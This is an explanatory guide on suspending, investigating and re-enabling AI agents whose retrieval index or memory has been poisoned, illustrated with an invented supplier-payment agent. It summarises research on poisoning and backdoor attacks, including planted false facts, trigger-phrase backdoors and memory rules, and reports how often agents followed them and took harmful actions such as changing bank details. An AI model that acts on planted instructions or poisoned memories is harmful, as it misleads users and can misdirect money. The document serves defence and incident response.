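# Returning an AI agent to service after its retrieval sources have been poisoned

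## How poisoned retrieval affects an agent, and what there is to switch back on

A retrieval-enabled agent is an AI system that fetches text from outside its language model, adds that text to the model's input, and can then call tools, which are software functions that send an email, query a database or make a payment. Companies build agents this way because a model on its own has no access to last week's contract or this morning's invoice. The text comes from a knowledge store, which includes the source documents, the search index over them, and any memories the agent has saved from earlier work.

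Anyone who can get text into an agent's retrieval store can influence what the agent says and does. A poisoned item is a document, passage, metadata field or memory that someone has planted or altered for that purpose. An organisation that finds one may suspend the agent and must then decide on re-enablement, which means restoring some or all of the agent's powers to retrieve, write to memory and act. That decision is hard to make well without knowing where the poison is and what it does to the agent.

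### One request, from document to payment

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's accounts-payable agent handles 400 payments a day and can change the bank details the company holds for a supplier. The agent's index holds 1,000,000 passages from contracts, supplier letters, emails and old invoices. Five of these passages are poisoned. All five give a new account number for one supplier, and the account belongs to a thief.

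Suppose an invoice from that supplier arrives. Long before this, an ingestion program collected documents from mailboxes, shared folders and a supplier portal, and split them into passages of a paragraph or two. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the index stored the lists. To find the supplier's current account number, the agent now sends a query. The embedding model turns the query into numbers too, and the retriever looks for the passages whose numbers are closest.

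*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measures how close a text T is to a question Q with the score Sim(f(Q), g(T)). Here f and g are the encoders that turn questions and texts into numbers (they can be the same encoder), and Sim is a standard measure of similarity such as the dot product. The retriever returns the k closest texts, meaning those with the highest scores. The paper's default for k is 5, and the invented agent uses 5 too.

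Those five passages go into the context, along with the invoice and the company's standing instructions. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. The model then proposes a tool call, either to pay the invoice or to update the account number first. Software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same loop of planning, choosing a tool, executing it and updating the agent's state. When the task is finished, many agents save a summary, a fact or a preference as a memory. On the next invoice, the agent searches its memories as well as its documents.

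Poison can enter at almost any of these steps. Zou and colleagues mention edits to Wikipedia pages, fake news sites, and insiders who can reach a company's private documents. Later in the process, someone with access to the index can change passages without altering the source documents, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a compromised database service that returns poisoned results. The agent's own tools are another entry path (the route by which a poisoned item gets into the store), since an email or web page that the agent reads during a task goes straight into the context and may end up in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which hostile text can reach an agent's memory.

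### What the poison consists of

False facts are the simplest kind of poisoned content. In the invented store, a letter gives the wrong account number in the same tone as every other supplier letter and contains no commands. Zou and colleagues point to earlier studies in which detectors caught planted instructions at very high rates. Detectors of that kind have little to catch in a false statement.

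An embedded instruction is directed at the agent itself and can do damage even if everything else in the document is true. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a coding assistant whose user wants a local copy of a popular software project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling AI systems to download and run a program, and the assistant can obey because it has a command-line tool.

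Metadata is information attached to a passage, such as its date, author or supplier number. Retrieval systems can filter and sort on it. An attacker could make a superseded letter look like the latest one by changing its date in the metadata, without altering the letter itself. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security test for agents, lists banking transaction metadata among the places where hostile text can sit, but only in passing. The well-known experiments plant text, so they don't show how well altering metadata works.

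Like a poisoned document, a poisoned memory may hold a false fact or an instruction, but it is stored in the agent's memory, and the agent itself may have written it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that would fit the invented company well. An email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a user preference and apply it to all later invoices, long after the email has left the context.

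### How little it takes

The experiments that established the problem date from 2024 and used models from before that year. Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, whose knowledge stores held 2,681,468, 5,233,329 and 8,841,823 texts. For each target question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting it. Their attacker could not read the store or query the model. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rate (the share of test attacks in which the system does what the attacker wanted) was 97%, 99% and 91% on the three sets. Across all eight models, it ranged from 88% to 99%.

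Five texts in 2.7 million is less than 0.0002% of the store, but the retriever returned only five texts per question, and on that first set about 96% of what it returned was planted. Nearly everything the model read supported the false answer. Similarly, the invented agent's store has only five poisoned passages in a million, but they could be all five of the passages it reads when it looks up that one supplier. The poisoned share of the store is therefore a nearly useless measure of danger. Random checks are also unlikely to find the planted passages, since a clerk who checked 1,000 passages would have about a 0.5% chance of finding even one of the five.

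An attacker also doesn't need to fill every slot. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that planted only one text per query and still beat existing attacks on several datasets.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents that take actions. They planted 20 items among the 23,000 stored experiences of a driving agent, 4 among the 10,000 passages used by a question-answering agent, and 2 among the about 700 stored experiences of an agent that handles hospital records. The planted items took effect only when a request contained a particular trigger phrase.

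The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. In the body of the paper, 81.2% is the share of tests in which every retrieved example was a planted one. The attacker's intended effect on the environment, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of tests. The poisoning rate is also higher than the abstract's figure in the case of 2 items in 700, which is nearly 0.3%.

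One rival attack filled the driving agent's retrieval with planted examples in only 18.5% of tests, yet it scored 37.8% on the final-effect measure. Partly poisoned retrieval may be enough to cause the effect, or the agent may sometimes crash even without poisoned retrieval. It is hard to tell which, because the results give no figure on that measure for an unattacked agent.

The AgentPoison finding that matters most for re-enablement is that accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by only 0.74 points on average. An organisation that tested such an agent on ordinary requests would see it perform normally, with the poison still in place.

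Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, an undated research post, tests newer agents that search several times before they answer. It used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions that require a chain of searches. Each question had a plausible wrong answer and fabricated documents to support it. The retriever was BM25, an older method that matches words without using embeddings, so the weakness does not depend on them.

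In the first experiment, the researchers placed a fabricated document directly in the agents' search results. About 80% of the final answers then exactly matched the false answer in the document, and accuracy dropped to nearly zero. The results were similar whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. The agents also searched less afterwards and reported higher confidence. They tried to verify what they had found and often failed to find support, but still gave the false answer.

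The second experiment is closer to real life. The researchers mixed the fabricated documents into a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, so the agent might or might not retrieve them. With one fabricated document per question, written to fit that question, the larger model gave the false answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. With three vaguer documents per question, designed for an attacker who does not know what users will ask, it gave the false answer 18.5% of the time.

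The drop from 80% to 23% probably has more to do with how often the larger model encountered the planted document than with how well it judged it. If the two experiments are otherwise comparable, the model encountered the document on roughly three questions in ten and usually gave its false answer when it did. This estimate is uncertain because the false answers were real mistakes that other models had made on the same questions, so a clean run might produce a few of them too.

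### Memory is harder for agents than fresh content

An agent that copes with a hostile web page may still act on malicious notes in its own memory. The best comparison is in AgentCanary, for which Li and colleagues ran twelve models as agents with working tools in sealed test environments. In the 104 memory-contamination tasks, the agent's memory already held a malicious rule tied to an ordinary-sounding phrase, and the user then made a harmless request containing that phrase. Another set of tasks hid instructions in fresh content that the agent had to read, such as an email or a file. A language model scored the safety of each run from 0 to 1, using the full record of the agent's actions, including file changes and network connections. A score of 0.5 or less counted as an unsafe outcome.

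The table shows the share of unsafe outcomes. The middle column gives results for the "Important" template, which presents the hidden instruction as a priority and was the most effective of the three wordings overall.

| Model | Instruction in fresh content | Rule already in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 7.2% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.4% | 35.6% |
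| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.9% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.4% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21.0% | 45.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 27.1% | 59.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.0% | 67.3% |

Every model did worse with memory, although the tasks in the two columns differ, so the gap does not measure trust in memory alone. More than a third of GPT-5.4's outcomes were unsafe with memory, compared with none in the other column. A company that tested its agent only against hostile emails would have learned little about this weakness.

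Claude Opus 4.6 resisted in all but four of the 104 tasks (3.8%). It recognised the danger in 87.5% of the tasks and finished the legitimate part of the job in 84.6%, so it did not stay safe by refusing everything. However, Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Li and colleagues chose it after a small internal trial in which its verdicts agreed best with human ones. A bias towards its own behaviour could have lowered its figure. That bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 3.8% and the runner-up's 26.0%, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

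The percentages for GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also do not match any whole number of tasks out of 104, which suggests that those three models attempted fewer tasks.

The software around the model also affects security. When Li and colleagues moved eight of the models between three agent frameworks, one model's overall security score shifted by 15 points, so a good result for a model in one product is weak evidence about the same model in another.

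Yang and colleagues studied how an agent's memory becomes poisoned, whereas AgentCanary starts with memory that is already poisoned. In each of 93 series of ordinary tasks, they put one poisoned tool result into the first task and let the agent carry on. They paired their main model, GPT-5.6-Luna, a later OpenAI model than the GPT-5.4 in AgentCanary, with five existing memory systems. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on the memory system. When they tuned the poison to each memory system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

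The poison also spread to new entries. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may record what it did, and that record then contains the poison too. Yang and colleagues found that in 18% to 40% of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved something poisoned, at least part of the poison came from entries the agent had written or rewritten after the original poisoned entry. With tuned poison, the range was 37% to 63%. These entries are derived copies, meaning summaries, cached answers, memories or records that come from a poisoned item and can carry its effect onward. Deleting the original does not remove them.

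Poisoning has less effect when the agent's memory already holds many conversations. With around 50 earlier conversations in memory, the agent followed the attacker in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one memory system it never did. But with the memory system that had the 5.3% rate, the agent still followed the attacker at least once in 45% of runs, and a short trial could easily miss a failure that occurs in so few tasks.

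### Why a restart is not a repair

Restarting the accounts-payable agent would have it paying invoices again within minutes, but its next query about that supplier would return the same five passages. A restart empties the context and ends any running task, but the agent then reconnects to the same index and memories.

According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey, an instruction in a prompt lasts for the session, while poison in an index or in memory stays there. A restart therefore removes only the prompt instruction. MemoryDojo in effect tested this by starting every task with a fresh context, and the poison still came back through memory. Reinstalling the model would not remove the poison either, because PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison both leave the model unchanged.

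Some of the damage may be outside the knowledge store. If the agent has already changed the supplier's bank details, the thief's account number is now in the company's payment records. Any program that pays from those records will use it, even one that never retrieves a document. Tracing the bad payment back to the five passages and correcting the record are separate jobs.

### Three powers

A suspended agent has lost three powers, and an organisation can restore them one at a time because different pieces of software control them.

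The retriever controls what the agent can read and from which sources, and it can be switched on for some sources and not others. The invented company could let its agent search signed contracts while keeping the supplier mailbox closed. Saved memories count as a source here, so the company can shut them off and leave the documents open.

An operator can let an agent read from memory without letting it write, because the two are separate operations. In MemoryDojo's design, the agent retrieves from memory before each task and writes to it afterward. With writing switched off, the agent can still do harm in the current task, but it cannot store what caused that harm and retrieve it in the next one.

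The agent acts through its tools, and an operator can remove a tool, cap the amounts it handles, or require a person's approval for each call. The accounts-payable agent's two most important tools pay invoices and change the account numbers on file for suppliers. Both perform high-impact actions, which are hard or impossible to reverse. Paying an invoice to the wrong account loses one sum, while changing the account number on file misdirects every later payment to that supplier until someone notices. It therefore makes sense to treat the two as separate permissions, even though both belong to the power to act.

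None of the agent's powers is harmless by itself, whatever order they return in. Salesforce's agents only retrieved and answered, but they still gave false answers with more confidence than before, and a clerk who trusted such an answer could make the bad payment by hand. Combining retrieval with memory writing is risky even with every tool switched off. If one of the five passages is still in the index, the agent can read it and save a note that the supplier has changed banks. Nothing visible happens that day, but the note is still in memory when the payment tool is switched back on.

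## What incident-response standards and laws require before a system returns

The invented company could let its agent read today, remember next week and make payments next month, or it could restore all three abilities this afternoon. Security teams have long faced similar choices with hacked servers. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, gives those teams the current advice of NIST, the US standards institute. The newer guidance on AI builds on this document.

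NIST wrote SP 800-61 Revision 3 under a law that covers US federal agencies, but any organisation may use it. It replaced a 2012 incident-handling guide and contains less procedure, because the details now change too often to keep up to date in one publication. Its core is a list of outcomes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF), a general catalogue of what a security programme should achieve. It includes short recommendations for each outcome, but companies have to work out the methods themselves.

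### NIST's seven outcomes, applied to a knowledge store

Seven CSF outcomes bear directly on a system's return. RS.MA-05, in the Respond function, concerns the decision to start recovering. RC.RP-01 to RC.RP-06, in the Recover function, cover the work from the first restoration to the declaration that recovery is over. Nelson and colleagues rate all seven as high priority. The middle column of the table paraphrases their recommendations, and the last column applies each one to the invented company.

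| Outcome | NIST's recommendation | Question about the knowledge store |
|---|---|---|
| RS.MA-05: criteria for starting recovery | Apply the criteria to known and assumed facts, and consider the disruption that recovery will cause | Do we know enough about how the poison got in and how far it spread to start cleaning? |
| RC.RP-01: carrying out the plan | Tell everyone with a recovery job what the plan is and which authorisations each part needs | Who may rebuild the index, clear memories or switch on the payment tool? |
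| RC.RP-02: choosing recovery actions | Weigh speed, precision and reliability, for example restoring only the affected files or all files | Do we delete five passages or rebuild the whole index? |
| RC.RP-03: checking backups | Look for signs of compromise or corruption before using a backup | Does this backup predate the first poisoned letter? |
| RC.RP-04: returning to normal operations | Restore essential services in the right order, confirm success with system owners and monitor performance | Which sources and tools do we need first, and who in accounts will confirm that they work? |
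| RC.RP-05: checking what was restored | Check restored assets, fix root causes before production use and verify the work before going online | Does the agent still retrieve anything poisoned, and could the same letter get in again? |
| RC.RP-06: declaring recovery over | Apply criteria for the end of recovery and write an after-action report | What result would let us close the incident? |

Starting recovery and switching the agent back on are separate decisions. The team begins repairs at RS.MA-05 and returns the agent to production only at RC.RP-05.

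Nobody has all the facts when repairs begin, so NIST's criteria cover both known and assumed characteristics of the incident. Nelson and colleagues also suggest factors for deciding when to start recovery, including how critical the system is, what the incident did to data and how recoverable the damage is. For the accounts-payable agent, the company would first want to know whether any supplier's bank details had changed. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that quick recovery can conflict with thorough investigation. For example, a team that deletes the five passages in the first hour may never learn which mailbox they came through.

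RC.RP-03 and RC.RP-05 both involve looking for indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as a known malicious file or a connection to an attacker's server. These indicators are less useful for a knowledge store, because a supplier letter with a false account number is an ordinary file that a malware scanner will pass. Last night's backup would pass too, because it is an exact copy of an index that already held the five passages. The company needs a known-good snapshot, a saved version of the store that it can show predates the poisoning or is free of it. Showing this takes evidence about dates, origins and content, and NIST leaves the details to the organisation.

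The choice in RC.RP-02 between the affected files and all files is also difficult. Deleting five passages takes minutes and leaves the other 999,995 in place, but it is enough only if those five are the only poisoned passages and the agent has made no copies derived from them. Restoring an old snapshot removes everything added since, so the company would lose genuine recent letters along with the false ones. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected assets can let an incident continue unnoticed, which is a reason not to rely on the quick deletion.

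RC.RP-05 is the most demanding outcome for returning the agent to service. It requires root causes to be fixed before production use, so a company that has cleaned its index but left the supplier portal open has not met it, no matter how well the agent does in that day's tests. RC.RP-04 adds monitoring after the return to check that the restoration was adequate. Recovery therefore ends after the agent is back online, when the company meets its own criteria under RC.RP-06.

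The guidance does not specify which role should approve a return to service, though it mentions authorisations for each part of the plan and advises working with system owners to confirm success. The "appropriate order" in RC.RP-04 refers to essential services. It neither recommends nor rules out restoring a single agent's powers one at a time.

### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8596) begins NIST's work of adapting the CSF to AI. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and planned to use them in an initial public draft. The profile goes through the CSF outcome by outcome and gives advice in three columns. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence,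 and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Each entry also has a proposed priority from 1 to 3, with 1 the highest.

A company with a poisoned payment agent would look in the Secure column, where the only advice for RS.MA-05, RC.RP-02, RC.RP-04, RC.RP-05 and RC.RP-06 is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." All five entries have the lowest priority.

Under RC.RP-01, Megas and colleagues note in their draft that AI systems may need recovery work that other systems don't, such as retraining a model. They rank restoring data from backups, updating software and changing credentials as the simplest recoveries, rolling back to an older version of the software as harder, and completely retraining the model as the hardest. This ranking reflects how much a team has to rebuild, so it understates the difficulty of recovering from a poisoned knowledge store. The model is unchanged and the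 repair is mostly a matter of restoring data, but the hard part is finding out what to remove. Under RC.RP-03, the draft adds that the team may need to change or augment data if it caused the incident.

The Defend column has more useful advice. Megas and colleagues recommend defining triggers for rolling back an AI component (RS.MA-05) and testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning (RC.RP-03). They also recommend that, before declaring the system back to normal, a team check restored components for "residual poisoning" and confirm that the system performs as expected, for instance in its accuracy and false-positive rate (RC.RP-05).

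The Defend entries are meant for AI that does security work, such as a model that flags suspicious logins. The same checks would suit a payment agent just as well, and the Secure column lacks them for no clear reason. They may be missing only because this is a preliminary draft. For now, a company running a payment agent would do better to borrow the Defend entries than to follow the Secure column, even though the Secure column was written for its situation.

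Even then, it would have to adapt them, because the examples of components to check are models and training data, not search indexes or saved memories. Accuracy on ordinary requests is also a weak test, as AgentPoison showed.

The draft's containment entry under Defend includes rapidly disabling a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges, but its recovery entries contain no procedure for restoring them. The closest recommendation is to tell stakeholders how long it will take to re-enable automated defences.

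### CoSAI's phased return

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS Open, comes closer to describing how a system returns to service. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends restoring service gradually, with leadership approval at key stages. Its recovery table also includes verification criteria and increased monitoring during recovery, with measures of normal and abnormal behaviour and scheduled reviews.

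CoSAI places most of its tests earlier, under eradication. They include penetration testing, red-team exercises (in which people play the attacker) and attempts to reproduce the original attack. CoSAI also advises thorough testing before a return to production. Reproducing the attack is especially useful with a poisoned store. The invented company could resubmit the invoice that led its agent to the five passages, using an isolated copy of the system, and check whether the agent still finds the thief's account number.

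The framework covers all of this in short bullet points, so each organisation has to decide what the phases are, what counts as passing and which leader approves. Its table of responsibilities has a row for taking a model offline but none for returning one to service.

### Playbooks that end after the cleaning

CoSAI also provides sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for particular attacks. They are based on CACAO, a machine-readable format for steps that people or software can carry out. Three deal with poisoned indexes or memories.

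The Poison-RAG playbook covers false metadata tags on indexed items, a form of attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technique of adding retrieved text to a model's input. When software finds a suspicious tag, the item is removed from the index and the metadata team is alerted. A person then removes, revises or approves the tags. The index is then rebuilt with new embeddings, and the incident is logged. The playbook has no step for running queries to check what the new index returns or for approving its use.

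This gap is more serious than it looks, because the playbook never suspends the whole system. It removes only the suspicious item from the index, so the system can keep answering requests. In effect, the return to service happens when the rebuilt index goes live with the cleaned item.

The memory-injection playbook has the same gap. It calls for isolating the agent's session from users while analysts examine the suspicious memories. The analysts then delete or relabel the malicious ones, and reset or retrain the agent if the attack affected its planning. The final step is logging. The playbook has no step for lifting the isolation and no test for deciding when to lift it.

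The AgentPoison playbook, which covers the trigger-phrase attack described earlier, calls for isolating suspicious records and having a person inspect the agent's memories. The team then purges the contaminated records, updates the index and resets the agent if necessary. Here too, the only remaining step is a log entry.

In all three playbooks, people review the suspicious material the team has already found, but a test after cleaning is meant to find what the team missed. An ordinary test would not be enough, because standard evaluations miss planted memories unless a specific query triggers them, as CoSAI recognises in its case study of memory injection.

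The playbooks could easily have a better ending, because CACAO supports conditions and loops. After the rebuild, the team would run the attack queries again. If a poisoned item still turned up, the procedure would return to the review step. Otherwise, it would wait for a named person's approval. The existing playbooks are only samples, and a busy organisation might automate them unchanged instead of using them with the recovery table, as a careful one would.

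### Isolating the smallest faulty part

Japan's guidance addresses a different risk, that organisations will shut down more than necessary. Security teams traditionally isolate a device, server or account. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that this is harder with AI because its behaviour depends on models, data and outside services working together. An organisation that cannot single out one contaminated file may have to stop the entire system.

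The institute advises isolating the "smallest possible unit", such as one data source or one outside service. For agents, it treats outside calls, individual modules and writes to user memory as units that an operator can stop separately. These units are close to the previous section's division into reading, remembering and acting. A company that built a switch for each unit to contain an incident could also use the switches to restore the agent's powers one by one.

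In one of the book's invented scenarios, a call-centre assistant looks up answers in an FAQ database. An attacker hides an instruction in the FAQ, and the assistant starts telling customers that returns are free. In the bad version, return requests overwhelm the warehouse, and the company cannot trace the cause and suspends its use of AI. In the good version, monitoring software detects the edit and switches to a backup FAQ, so service continues without interruption.

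The good version depends on the backup being clean, but the scenario has no step for checking it, although NIST's RC.RP-03 calls for one. Switching to the backup also returns the system to service, so the company has no chance to run a test in between.

Isolating a small part of the system is safe only when the team has found every affected part. If the assistant had already saved a note that returns are free, it could go on giving the wrong answer after the switch. The AI Safety Institute would address this with detailed records of a system's components and their dependencies, including retrieval data and user memory. Such records might let a team trace the note. Without them, a narrower isolation is more likely to miss an affected part.

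The book also differs from CoSAI's framework on human approval. The AI Safety Institute describes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would infer an incident's cause and choose the smallest containment measure, as part of a loop that runs automatically from detection through recovery. In one scenario, the software isolates mislabelled training data and restores a model before any person intervenes.

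Automatic containment is fairly easy to defend because people can usually undo a mistaken isolation with little harm, but automatic return is much harder to defend for an agent that can change bank details. Poisoned text might also mislead the AI judge, and CoSAI warns that attackers may target the AI tools used in investigations. The institute presents the automatic loop as a future outlook and leaves detailed procedures to later guides, so an organisation should not treat it as advice to remove people from the decision today.

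### What European law adds

The guidance described so far is voluntary for a private company. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding, but the two duties most relevant here apply only to high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and some safety functions in critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the two duties probably would not apply to the accounts-payable agent.

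The EU AI Act would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants. Suppose someone plants a false hiring guideline in the agent's knowledge store and it starts marking down older applicants. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and unlawful age discrimination could qualify. An incident is also serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment.

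Under Article 73, the system's provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The provider is the company that developed the system, or had it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

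The provider must also investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not have to wait for their permission. This applies to cleaning, because deleting the false hiring guideline removes the main evidence, and rebuilding the index destroys the record of what the agent could retrieve at the time. It would be risky to treat a repair as separate from the investigation, because the same paragraph of the law includes corrective action among the things an investigation must cover.

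Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations that use it. The provider can satisfy both articles by disabling the agent at once, then saving a full copy of the documents, index and memories and informing the authority before cleaning anything. CoSAI gives compatible advice on evidence. It recommends making forensic copies before containment and preserving the vector database, which holds the embeddings.

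Under Article 26, a company that uses someone else's high-risk system must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority when it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. None of these articles sets a specific test for switching the system back on or requires an authority to approve its return in every case. When it returns, the system must still meet the Act's general requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

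Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 20 is among the postponed duties. Article 73 is in a different chapter but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates.

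Contract law may matter sooner in some countries. The AI Safety Institute discusses a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which national legislatures can adopt. Under the model law, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user had no reason to expect it and the other party knew or should have known that. A company that knew its agent's sources had been poisoned and restarted the agent without testing it would find it harder to claim that it had no reason to expect the next bad order.

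### The documents compared

A company can combine NIST's checks, CoSAI's phases and approvals, and Japan's separate switches into a reasonable outline for returning an agent to service, but none of these documents sets a passing score. CoSAI mentions performance and fairness thresholds before "full go-live" but gives no figures. The only numerical cut-off in its playbooks, an anomaly score of 0.85, is for detecting suspicious training data, not for deciding whether a system can return.

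| Document | Phased return | Tests before return | Approver | Numeric threshold for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues (SP 800-61r3) | Essential services in order; no stages for a single system | Checks on backups and restored assets | Authorisations required; no role named | None |
| Megas and colleagues (draft IR 8596) | Nothing specific | Standard practice under Secure; residual poisoning and performance under Defend | None named | None |
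| CoSAI, main framework | Yes | Penetration tests, red-teaming, attack reproduction | Leadership at key stages | Mentioned, without figures |
| CoSAI, three poisoning playbooks | No | None after cleaning | None | None |
| AI Safety Institute | Separate controls for each part, but no sequence for return | None specified | None; recovery could be automatic | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 73 | No | No specific test; the system must conform to the Act | No routine approval; authorities informed before evidence changes | None; deadlines for reporting only |

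## Suspending the agent and finding what was poisoned

Suppose a supplier phones the example company to complain that it has received no money for almost three weeks. The accounts team opens the supplier's record and finds that the payment agent changed the bank details on file. The company now knows about one bad action but not its cause, and the agent is still making 400 payments a day.

### The first steps, in order

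The company should start by disabling the two tools that pay invoices and change bank details, and by holding any payments still in the queue. Disabling a tool changes nothing in the documents, index or memories, so the company can do this before making the forensic copies that CoSAI recommends. The block should go in the software that carries out tool calls, because an agent told in its prompt not to pay anyone might still follow instructions the attacker planted.

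Next, the company stops memory writes and the ingestion program. An agent that keeps saving memories may add derived copies or overwrite entries that investigators need, and each ingestion run may bring in another false letter.

The third step is to quarantine suspect sources by stopping the retriever from reading them while leaving the files in place. Nobody knows yet how the poison got in, so the company should suspect every source that outsiders can write to, including the supplier portal and the mailboxes. It should also block the agent from reading its saved memories. CoSAI's short-term containment measures for systems with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, but doing this before copying the data would erase evidence that blocking reads would preserve.

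The company then saves a record of what each of the agent's credentials for the bank, the email system and the supplier database allowed and when the agent used it, and revokes them all. Revoking access to backups is as important as revoking access to money. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which the agents that do the damage can also alter the backups, so a restore may fail or bring the malicious rule back.

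The last step is to copy everything before anyone deletes or repairs it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the places where attacks on agents persist, and their list is a good checklist of what to copy. The second column applies it to the payment agent.

| Where an attack can persist | What to copy |
|---|---|
| Session | Prompts, tool results and the context of unfinished tasks |
| Index | Source documents, passages, metadata, embeddings and ingestion records |
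| Memory | Every entry, with earlier versions and the task that wrote it |
| Workspace | Files that the agent created or downloaded |
| Access tokens | Permissions and usage records |
| Other agents | Messages and shared memories |
| Update channel | Installed versions of plugins, tool descriptions and software packages |

The company also needs the agent's logs and those of the systems around it, such as the bank and the supplier database. CoSAI recommends keeping the model's raw outputs, because the same model may answer the same input differently the next time. Investigators should work on a second copy and leave the first untouched, which also helps where the law restricts changes to a system under investigation.

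### Full shutdown or partial suspension

A full shutdown stops retrieval, memory and every tool, while a partial suspension leaves some of them running. For example, the hypothetical company might let its agent answer staff questions from signed contracts while people make the payments.

Full shutdown is right when the operator cannot disable the dangerous tools separately, suspects a stolen credential, or does not know which sources to distrust. The last condition applies to the invented company on the first day. During a shutdown, its staff would have to process every payment by hand, which is expensive, but the company may be unable to recover a payment made to a thief.

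Partial suspension is right when the evidence points to a particular source, the operator can enforce the limits outside the model, and stopping the agent completely would cause harm. An agent that sorts urgent messages for a hospital might meet all three conditions. Most investigations will probably move from a broad suspension to a narrower one, because the team only learns which parts it can trust as it traces the poison.

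Both choices can damage evidence. Shutting down the process erases the context of any running task, so the team should save that context first if that won't delay the block on payments. A partly suspended agent keeps using its store and adding to its logs, which may push out older entries, so it should run on a separate copy of the store.

Operators may also need to suspend other agents that read the same sources. In Matsuoka's hypothetical attack, several agents read the same poisoned memory. Some have tools that can cause damage, while others can only draft text but can still pass on the malicious rule. If the company's customer-service agent searches the same index as the payment agent, it can retrieve the same false letters.

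### Following the log back to a passage

With the copies made, investigators can work backwards from the changed bank details. CoSAI's list of things to log includes the documents an agent retrieved, the tools it called, and a trace ID, which links all the events in one task. Investigators find the tool call that changed the bank details and use its trace ID to look up what the agent had retrieved. The log should hold the exact text as well as the document's name, since someone may have edited the document afterwards.

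In the invented case, the log lists five passages. Four are genuine, and the fifth is a letter that contains the thief's account number and a statement that it replaces all earlier details. Of the five poisoned passages in the case, only this letter was in the index at the time of the change.

The account number makes this letter easy to pick out. Often, though, several passages could have caused the output. The investigator can then remove one passage from the logged prompt, rerun the model with simulated tools, and see whether the bad action disappears. Each version of the prompt needs several runs because outputs vary.

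Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, automate this test with a program called RAGCharacter. During normal use, it logs each query, the retrieved passages, the full prompt and the answer. After a bad answer, it works through these steps:

1. It finds the highest-ranked passage containing the bad answer, masks the matching words and runs the model again. If the bad answer disappears, the search can stop there.
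2. Otherwise, it masks up to five whole passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose removal weakens the bad answer most.
3. Within that passage, it tests up to five sentences and then up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It repeatedly halves the best phrase, keeping the part that matters, until it has a short span of characters.

Because the program edits the logged prompt and leaves the index alone, the retriever cannot bring in different passages and confuse the result.

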